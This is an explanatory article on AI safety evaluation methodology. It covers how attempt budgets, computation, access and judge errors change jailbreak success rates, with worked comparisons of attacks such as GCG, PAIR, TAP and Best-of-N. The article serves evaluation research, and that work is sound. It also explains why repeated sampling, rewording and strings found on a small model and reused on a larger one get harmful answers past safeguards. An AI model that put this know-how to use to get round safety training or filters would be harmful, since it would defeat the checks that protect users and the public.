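# How the choice of attack strength shapes the results of AI safety evaluations

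## What is attack strength, and who decides it?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or whether someone can get it to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Developers test their own models, as do government institutes, hired specialists and academic researchers. Readers usually see the result as a single figure or sentence, such as "the model gave harmful help on 4% of requests" or "the testers found no way past its filters". That result depends on how hard the testers tried. Attack strength, or effort, means everything they used to try to make the model fail: their attempts, computation, time and skill, and their access to the model and its defences. A model that withstands ten attempts by a student may fail under a thousand attempts by a specialist, and both results can be correct.

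### Safeguard tests and capability tests

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. A safeguard test checks whether someone can get past it. The target of the attack is the model together with its safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user.

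To score a safeguard test, testers list harmful goals, attack the target on each, and have a judge decide which responses count as successes. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. Suppose testers try each of 100 goals 50 times and count a goal as reached after a single success. If 30 goals have one success each and the rest have none, the ASR is 30%, although only 30 of the 5,000 tries worked.

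A capability test measures the best a model can do, for instance at finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. Bringing out that performance is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: improving prompts, providing tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and using software to lead the model through a task in steps. The institute estimates that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training. Although nobody is attacking the model in the usual sense, effort plays the same part as in a safeguard test, and too little of it makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

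### The choices that make up effort

Effort is a bundle of choices, and no single party makes all of them.

| Choice | What it covers | Who normally sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The attempt budget (K), the largest number of tries allowed for each goal | The authors of the study set it, sometimes by keeping the default of an earlier attack. |
| Search method | Whether tries come from a fixed list, a program that searches, or people | The testers choose it. |
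| Computation | Processing spent on finding attacks and, in capability tests, the token budget: how much text the model may read and write on one task | The testers set it within what they can afford. |
| Hours | Working time before the result is due | Whoever commissions the test sets it, and before a release the developer's timetable limits it. |
| Skill | The testers' experience with attacks and with the subject, such as biology | Whoever recruits the testers sets it. |
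| Access | What the testers can see and change in the target | The developer sets it for a closed model; for a model with public weights, anyone has full access to the weights. |
| Knowledge of the defence | What the testers know about how the safeguards work | The developer decides what outsiders learn; people who test their own defence know all of it. |
| Stopping rule | When the search ends, with or without a success | The testers set it, beforehand or as they go. |

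Whether an attack is static or adaptive depends on both its search method and the attacker's knowledge of the defence. A static attack stays the same whatever the target does, while testers design or adjust an adaptive attack for the particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*: an attacker may know everything inside the model, see only its outputs and the numerical scores behind them, or see only the finished text, as an ordinary user does. They also follow an old convention of security research by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computation, though other studies assume much less.

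In principle, the threat model determines attack strength. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what resources and information they have. Chouldechova and colleagues include both in their formal definition, along with the criterion for success and the range of harmful goals. Two tests with different attack budgets therefore measure different quantities, and a larger sample does not make them comparable.

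In practice the developer often writes the threat model. Under the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve and, preferably, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The developer then gathers the evidence, and third parties either collect some of it or review it. The developer may withhold commercially sensitive details of the safeguards from some of those involved. Following this procedure still leaves a good deal of discretion, because "a malicious user" can mean almost any amount of effort. Real attackers differ widely in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing power, as the institute's elicitation protocol notes.

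### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists have had to confront this sort of discretion too. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) gave the name "researcher degrees of freedom" to the choices a study leaves open to its researchers, such as whether to collect more data, leave out some observations or drop one of the groups. Any of these choices can change the result. To show how much, they ran a real experiment on 20 students and, using accurately reported numbers, concluded that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made the listeners nearly a year and a half younger.

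They then measured the problem by simulation, using random data with no effect in it and a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. A researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, or their average, got a false alarm 9.5% of the time. One who added ten observations per group whenever the first test found nothing got 7.7%. Combining four common freedoms raised the rate to 61%. Repeated testing alone raised it to 22% for a researcher who started with ten observations per group, tested again after every new one, and stopped when the test found an effect or the group reached fifty.

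Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right choice and the researcher's desire for a particular result, not dishonesty. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the trouble arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis and so sincerely denies having searched for a result. In their notation, the researcher computes T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about how to analyse them. Because φ depends on y, different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis. The false-alarm rate therefore has to account for every analysis the researcher would have run, whatever the data.

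The same thing could happen in a safety test. A team tries its new filter against one published attack, finds that the attack almost never works, and publishes the result. It ran only one test and reported it honestly. Had the attack worked, though, the team would probably have repaired the filter and tested again, so the published success rate would have been low either way.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) extends the argument to behavioural experiments on AI models, and includes retry limits and token budgets among the choices open to researchers. The problem is worse than in psychology because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, rather than the weeks and wages needed for another group of human participants, and because discarded runs leave no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate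 to drift towards a number seen beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of reasonable choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to no anchoring to the reverse effect. Vaccaro proposes preregistration, which means depositing a study's plan before its results are known.

Safety measurements vary in the same way, though some vary more than others. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a case in which either 26.87% or 42.00% of the same answers from a model counted as misaligned, depending only on whether the threshold included a score of exactly 30. That choice concerns how answers are judged, while *ASSERT* (2026) examined a choice closer to effort by comparing methods of eliciting bad behaviour. On tests of how models respond to a crisis, the worst-case method and a naturalistic mixture gave rates more than 30 points apart. On tests of whether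 models infer sensitive facts about people, no choice of judge, scoring rule or elicitation method moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured for each kind of behaviour.

### Why low effort produces false safety

In psychology, flexibility mostly produces false discoveries, because the more analyses researchers try, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance that isn't real. In safety testing, the main risk is missing a real weakness by trying too few attacks. If testers try a thousand jailbreaks and only the last one works, it would be odd to dismiss it as a fluke, since an attacker could use it too. Had they stopped after ten, they would have reported that the model resisted jailbreaks.

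The claim "Nobody with these resources can get this model to do that" covers every possible attack within a budget. One working attack refutes it, however the testers found it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because an untried attack might still work. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the general point for computer security that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply similar reasoning to capability tests. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails may only have needed better prompts, further training or other tools, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that a model's measured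 robustness is sensitive to how much the testers could spend, since an attacker needs only one technique that works and a defender must guard against many.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failed search for dangerous uses could support a claim about misuse if the testers were better at finding such uses than the attackers they stand in for, perhaps because the testers had a version of the model without safety training. They think current evaluations don't meet this condition. Meeting it also wouldn't help with a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities the testers never brought out.

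Testers can also report how much effort an attack took. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats an attack exercise as a way to estimate how much work a malicious person would need to get past the safeguards, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. This is more informative than reporting only that both models were broken. But the figure depends on which experts made the attempt, and someone with a better idea might have needed less time.

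A successful attack proves a weakness only if the success is real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked AI judges against human labels on the outputs of models under attack and found that the judges did no better on average than a coin toss. Some of the reported gains from attacks that make many tries were judging errors. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) explains that these attacks are especially prone to such errors because each try gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If a judge errs on 1 harmless answer in 100, and its errors are independent, then 50 tries against a model that never gives a harmful answer will still produce a "success" about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Making many tries with an unchecked judge therefore leads to the same kind of false discoveries that the psychologists made. Checking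 the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, removes most of this worry. Even a real success proves a weakness only under the conditions of the test, so an attack that requires access to the model's inner workings does not show what someone with only a chat window could do.

### Who gains from a high number and who from a low one

Unlike in psychology, where nearly everyone wanted a significant result, the parties to a safety test want different things, and each controls part of the effort.

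Researchers who propose a new attack benefit from reporting a high success rate. Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers report their attack at one setting, typically the one with the highest success rate the available resources allow, and don't show how it performs with fewer resources. Comparisons with older attacks also suffer. For example, other researchers usually run one well-known automatic attack at its default settings, which use many steps and make it look inefficient, although it can reach a substantial success rate with far fewer.

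Researchers who propose a defence benefit from a low attack success rate, and the easiest way to get one is to test against a weak attack. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Developers' incentives are closer to those of researchers who propose a defence. A low attack success rate (ASR), or a low score on a test of dangerous capability, makes it easier to release a model on time, while a high one may mean delay or costly extra safeguards. The same companies want high scores on ordinary coding or mathematics benchmarks, so they know how to get the best performance out of a model, but they have less reason to do so when the task is dangerous. However, a developer that misses a weakness may have to deal with it in public after release, which gives its own security staff good reason to look hard. Outside testers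 build their reputations by finding weaknesses, but with a closed model they depend on the developer for access, and perhaps for the next invitation.

None of this requires cheating. When the first attack on a new defence fails, the defence's developer has a result to publish, while the attacker has more work to do. Both can give respectable reasons for stopping or continuing.

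## How does the number of attempts change the reported success rate?

A language model can give different answers to the same request because it picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates (a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness). A model that refuses a harmful request once may therefore comply when someone sends the same words again. Testers usually count a goal as achieved after one success, so they can raise the attack success rate (ASR) just by trying more often.

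Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the variation. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### At least one success in K attempts

Suppose a request has the same probability p of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts don't affect one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

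1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, even though the model stays the same.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 9% | 32% | over 99.9% |
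| 1% | 1% | 39% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The attempts needn't all come from one attacker. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a million queries a day each carry a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average.

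Real attacks can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, so p rises. A company that notices the attempts may stop them early. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

### Why the average chance is not enough

Two models might both score 5% when testers try each request once. With the first model, every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt. With the second, 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 attempts per request, the first model's attack success rate is 92% and the second's is still 5%.

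Extra attempts only help with requests that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. For a given average, the ASR after many attempts is highest when every request has the same chance of success, and it falls as the chances spread towards 0 and 1. Putting the average p into the formula therefore overstates the ASR whenever requests differ.

In practice, success rates from one attempt and from many attempts differ a great deal. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, used no jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five small open models. They compared these with a single answer generated by always picking the most likely next word.

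| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B look about equally safe after one answer, but very different after 10,000. The ranking of two models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of samples, but to more of them after 1,000. Tests with ten and 10,000 samples would therefore give opposite safety rankings for these two models, even if both tests were done correctly. The middle column isn't exactly the K = 1 point of the same curve, because taking the most likely word is not the same as drawing one random sample.

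The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request, none of them meant as an attack, and found that rewording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance from about one in a million to nearly one in five. A p measured on one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will give harmful answers when people ask in their own words.

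Even a modest test can give the wrong result if it samples only one answer per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single try misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and warns that two evaluators using different random seeds could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### The best of 392 answers against a single one

The number of attempts can also determine which of two attacks looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a case from 2023, when Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their new attack, Generation Exploitation, with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known program that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, Huang's team reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

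Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model generates text. Huang's team used 49 combinations of settings and generated eight answers with each, for 392 answers per request. A scoring program then chose the most promising answer and passed it to the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps on each request, kept the final string and generated one answer with it.

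The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded, while the 0.31 is the share for which one particular answer did. A request with only a 1% chance of success per answer would almost certainly count as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second. As a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced during its search and counting the request as a success if any of them works. This would match the number of answers, but not the computation used to produce them.

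They also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They used the same 100 requests but took 49 answers at each combination of settings instead of eight, and added two higher temperatures. On the 13B model, a single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every combination, and this rate changed only at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose markedly with temperature.

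The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers could rise while the average single-answer success rate stayed the same, because higher temperature made some requests less likely to succeed and moved others from almost no chance to a small one. A request that drops from a 100% chance to 80% lowers the single-answer average a lot but still succeeds at least once in 49 answers. A request that rises from 0% to 3% barely changes the average but now has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the settings' apparent effect on this model therefore came from combining more varied answers with many attempts. On the 7B model, the single-answer rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings had some effect of their own there.

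Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much elaborate jailbreaks add to plain repetition. A survey by Junjie Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request for each jailbreak but only one for the baseline, the unchanged request. Chouldechova's team tried each unchanged request 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the survey, and the ASR reached 0.83 at a temperature of 2.0. The best jailbreak in the survey had scored 0.88 (±0.04) on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

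The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree in most cases. The very high temperature is another reason for caution, because it encourages rambling text that a judge may misread. Many of the survey's 160 "harmful" requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't harmful, so 0.83 doesn't mean that the model was dangerous on 83% of topics. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. But this flaw also affects the jailbreaks' scores, since Chu's team tested them on the same requests.

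They recommend that anyone who scores a new attack on the best of K tries show that it beats K plain repeats. Best-of-N, an attack that makes a small random change to the request on each try, would be a harder baseline.

### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare ASRs. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates must be comparable. Their analogy is a medical trial. Nobody would accept a comparison between two-year survival on a new treatment and three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer fails in the same way.

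The second condition, measurement validity, requires each ASR to be an accurate measurement of the quantity it stands for. Harmless requests in a list of harmful ones break this condition, and so does a judge that makes more errors on one target than on another. If α is the true success rate on single answers, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its errors fall differently, the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for both systems, which sounds fair, doesn't prevent this.

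Readers often can't check either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that authors frequently define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. Authors also use the same label for different measures. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best variant. If three variants each succeed on a different 20% of requests, the first definition gives 60% and the second gives 20%.

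Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want authors to report the success rate of every attack variant, the best and average rates, and the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. This takes little extra work, since anyone who reports a best case has already generated the data for the rest. But each variant is also an extra attempt, which can raise the combined share even if variety doesn't help. Ten variants ought to succeed on more requests than ten repeats of one variant before anyone attributes the higher share to variety.

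This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to find a failure to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues direct their argument at people who calculate success rates from such tests and compare them.

### How rearranging the attempts reversed a ranking

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests for each combination of attack and model. It then varied the number of tries for two of the attacks on one of the models, Vicuna-7B. One attack, DeepInception, sets the request in a fictional scene, and the other, called rewriting, rephrases the request repeatedly.

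| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Original arrangement | ASR | Revised arrangement | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One answer | 32% | Five answers | 66% |
| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original arrangement and trailed by 50 under the revised one. Originally, it could generate up to 25 answers per request while DeepInception could generate only one, so its lead was weak evidence that it was the stronger attack. The revised arrangement allowed each attack at most five answers, but it also cut rewriting's starting points from five to one, and a search that starts badly may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer answers from the effect of fewer searches.

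DeepInception's result also fits the earlier point about averages. If every request had a 32% chance of success per answer, five answers should have produced an ASR of about 85%. The observed ASR was 66%, as one would expect if some requests nearly always succeeded and others rarely did. With only 50 requests and one run, though, chance could explain part of the gap.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times without changing the wording. They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. The ASR for the unchanged requests had been 0% with all three judges when the model answered each request once. After 100 answers, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge.

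The highest success rate came from keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%. The lowest rate came from Qwen3-30B, a language model given written instructions to check whether an answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. One of the researchers read through the answers and estimated the rate at about 42%, which the paper describes as an informal and subjective estimate.

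If the true figure is between 42% and 50%, it is still a large increase from zero for a model that would have looked safe after one round. A 0.7% chance of success per answer on every request would be enough to explain it. One round of 50 requests would then most likely produce no successes, while 100 rounds would succeed at least once on about half the requests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They treat this as a hypothesis because more sampling also produces more incoherent text, which a judge may count as a success. They did not repeat the experiment or formally validate the judges.

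### How attempts multiply the judge's errors

The K-attempt formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. The judge in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, so it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 392. With 392 attempts per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost every request.

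Errors at this rate can hide a real but small weakness. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, it will give at least one harmful answer to 9.5% of requests in 100 attempts. With a judge that recognises every harmful answer but also flags 1% of harmless ones, testers would report a success rate of about 67%. They would report 63% for a perfectly safe model, and with a realistic number of requests they could easily fail to tell the two models apart.

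Missed successes distort the reported success rate less when there are many attempts. A judge that overlooks half of all harmful answers in effect halves the chance of recording a success on each attempt. If a request has a 5% chance of success per attempt, testers would then have a 72% chance of recording at least one success in 50 attempts, instead of 92%, and further attempts would narrow the gap. A strict judge is therefore better than a lenient one for repeated attempts, even if the two make equally many errors on single answers.

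A judge's error rate isn't fixed at 1%, though, but varies with the kind of output it grades. A decent judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a harmful answer. For about four in five of the requests that Angell and colleagues put to Olmo-3-7B, their judge found nothing harmful among 10,000 answers per request, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged 1 answer in 100. The same judge does worse on messier output. It selected the answers for human review in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and the reviewers rated many of them harmless.

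*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge that flagged between 61% and 70% of the answers to harmless requests, across four models. It had learned to detect whether the model refused, so it counted ordinary helpful answers as successful jailbreaks. Keyword matching has the same weakness. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, an attack that translated requests into less common languages had the highest average attack success rate of the eight attacks by keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest by the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). The attack tried each request four times, once per language. The researchers read the 50 answers selected from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

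Judge errors can also change how attacks rank. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

They recommend that testers keep collecting flagged answers for each request after the first. If people would confirm 30% of an attack's flagged answers, one flag gives 30% confidence in a real success, while five independent flags give 83% confidence that at least one is real. But this assumes that every request has the same share of false flags. If a model never gives a harmful answer to a particular request, all five flags will be false, and testers can find this out only by reading the answers.

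### Counting only consistent successes

Monteuuis and colleagues propose almost the opposite rule. Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a jailbreak as successful only if all k repeats succeed. They complain that a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 80% may work only five times in ten when repeated. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is pᵏ. A jailbreak with a 50% chance per attempt has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times.

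One study requires unanimous "harmful" verdicts at two stages. During the search for jailbreaks, each candidate goes to the target model k times and is kept only if the judge calls every answer harmful. When the finished jailbreaks are scored, the judge gives k verdicts, and all of them must be "harmful". Across four attacks, five open models and two judges, going from one verdict to ten lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the attacks' ranking by ASR. For example, the ASR of PAIR, an attack in which a second model refines the prompts, fell from 96% to 80%.

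The ASR didn't fall at all when the judge's temperature was set to zero to remove its randomness. The whole drop had come from inconsistent verdicts, so at this stage the measure captures how repeatable the verdicts are and can't detect a judge that makes the same mistake every time. The sizes of the drops are also uncertain, because the paper gives the number of prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts, a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

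At the search stage, the consistent success rate measures how reliably an attack works when someone reuses it. This matters to someone who wants to publish or sell a jailbreak, or who needs a long run of harmful answers without a refusal. It is a poor guide to whether a determined person can get one answer. Both imaginary models scored 5% on one attempt. The first complies with 92% of requests within 50 tries, yet its consistent success rate over 50 tries is practically zero. The second scores 5% on both measures. The first model therefore looks safer when judged by consistency, although a patient attacker could get it to answer nearly any request.

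Monteuuis and colleagues accept that "at least one" is the right rule for an attacker who is satisfied with any success. Such an attacker must also be able to recognise the success, which is easy if the other 49 answers are refusals but much harder if they are confident but wrong instructions. A novice who can't tell which answer to trust may need a jailbreak that works nearly every time.

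## In what units can the effort of an attack be measured?

The number of attempts is a fair measure of effort only if each attempt takes about the same amount of work. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception and GCG each produced one final answer per request. DeepInception put the request into a ready-made template, while GCG first ran 250 search steps with 512 candidate strings in each, or 128,000 candidates in all. The two attacks were equal in number of answers, but GCG needed far more computation.

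Many automated attacks use a second language model, called a helper model, to write or improve the prompts, so testers can count calls to the helper as well as calls to the target. They can also count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs when it runs a model.

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target | How often the attacker needs access to the model under attack | Helper models, the length of each call, preparation on other models | The attacker and the target's provider |
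| Calls to helper models | Automated work on the prompts | The helper's size and quality | The attacker, and the helper's provider if there is one |
| FLOPs | Processing by the target, helpers and judge | Human work and limits on access | Anyone who runs the models; outsiders can only estimate it for a closed model |
| Money | What the attacker pays at current prices | Free access, unpaid work, later price changes | The attacker; outsiders can estimate it from price lists |
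| Elapsed time | How soon the attack succeeds | How many machines or people work at once | The attacker |
| Expert hours | Human labour | Differences in skill, earlier experience, computation | Whoever employs the experts |

The choice of unit can decide which attack appears to take less effort. Suppose two attacks both get a harmful answer to the same request, and each call to the target costs $0.01 while each call to the helper costs $0.006.

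| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target | 100 | 4 |
| Calls to the helper | 0 | 200 |
| Total cost | $1.00 | $1.24 |

Attack B needs one twenty-fifth as many target calls but costs 24% more. If the helper's price fell below $0.0048 a call, B would be the cheaper attack, even though neither the attacks nor the target had changed. If the provider suspended accounts after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with one account could complete only B, whatever the prices.

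### Calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for calls to the target as the main unit when the attacker can see only the model's answers. Every such attack has to call the target, while only some use a helper. Providers also limit these calls, since they cap the rate of requests and may suspend accounts. Anyone running an attack can count its calls exactly. The paper counts every answer the target generates, including refusals, blocked answers and those from a warm-up phase.

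They ran 11 attacks on five models with up to 100 target calls per request, and recorded the ASR after each call. In one of the attacks, TAP, a helper model develops several lines of prompts and drops the weaker ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. The test had 200 requests, so TAP's early lead was 34 requests and Best-of-N's later lead was only nine.

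The same reversal appeared when He and colleagues averaged the results for all five models on a different set of 100 requests. TAP led Best-of-N by 36.4% to 27.2% after five calls, the two tied at 59.6% after 30, and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100. PAIR ranked last of eight attacks after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. On GPT-4o, however, Best-of-N still trailed TAP after 100 calls, by 54.5% to 85.0% on the original 200 requests.

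He and colleagues also resampled the requests 2,000 times to see how much the curves depended on which requests were in the test. The broad patterns remained, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at particular budgets. They therefore warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget. The resampling did not measure how much the results would vary if the attacks were run again.

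The amount of work in a target call also varies. The study let ordinary models write up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer and reasoning models up to 3,072. In a conversation, the model also has to process everything said so far. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the model processes 27,500 tokens over ten exchanges in one conversation, compared with 5,000 over ten separate requests, unless the provider reuses earlier processing.

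Attackers can also do most of the work before they contact the target. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) searched for GCG strings on a small open model and then used them on Qwen3-8B, a larger model that stood in for a closed one. The strings worked on 15% of requests within ten queries. A provider that saw only those queries would have no record of the search.

### Calls to helper models

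He et al. count helper calls separately from target calls. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, the ReNeLLM attack needed one target call and an average of 17.46 helper calls per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls, though it stopped early when it succeeded, and made an average of 7.14 helper calls. ReNeLLM is therefore more efficient if the attacker is worried about being blocked, and PAIR if helper calls are expensive.

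The difference was larger at a 90% success rate. ReNeLLM needed four target calls and about 30 helper calls, while Rainbow Teaming, which builds a varied collection of prompts, needed 82 target calls and about 20 helper calls. After each rewrite, ReNeLLM also uses another model to check that the request is still harmful, but He and colleagues don't count these checks or the judge's verdicts as helper calls.

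Helper calls also vary in usefulness. When He and colleagues replaced one small helper model with another of similar size, the average ASR of the AutoDAN attack rose from 27.7% to 49.0% on the larger set of requests. The ASR of most other attacks changed by about five points or less. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* compared helpers that differ much more in ability and found, across more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, that more capable models were better attackers. Two attacks that each make 20 helper calls may therefore differ greatly in strength.

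### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues put all the automated work on one scale by counting FLOPs. If a model has N parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and processes L tokens, one pass through the model takes about

2 × N × L

operations. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. At each GCG step, the attacker tests 128 candidate strings and also calculates which changes look promising. Ehghaghi and colleagues count this as 131 passes. With 100 tokens in each, one step takes about 210 trillion operations, or roughly 50 times as many as the answer.

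One study ran GCG, PAIR and a set of templates named JailBroken on ten models, with up to ten queries per request. For each combination of attack and model, it plotted a risk-compute curve, which shows what share of requests had succeeded by the time a given average amount of computation had been spent. It also recorded how much computation it took for half of the requests to succeed.

On one 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, all three attacks reached a 100% success rate within ten queries. But GCG used 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%. The final success rates alone would make the attacks look equally good.

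These ratios are more reliable than the absolute figures. The paper reports that GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach 50% on this model, but by the paper's own formula a single GCG step would take more than three times that. The ratios also depend on whether the judge's computation is counted as part of the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues include it, and their judge reads about 2,000 tokens at a time, which takes about 32 trillion operations by the same formula. At typical text lengths, one GCG step then takes about seven times as much computation as one template attempt. If the attacker reads the answers personally instead of using a judge model, it takes about fifty times as much.

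A model can also look more robust on this scale just because it is bigger. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with GCG, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. The largest has about 14 times as many parameters, so each search step takes about 14 times as much computation, which could account for most of the increase. But some of the added resistance was real, since GCG's success rate after ten queries fell from 99% to 73%.

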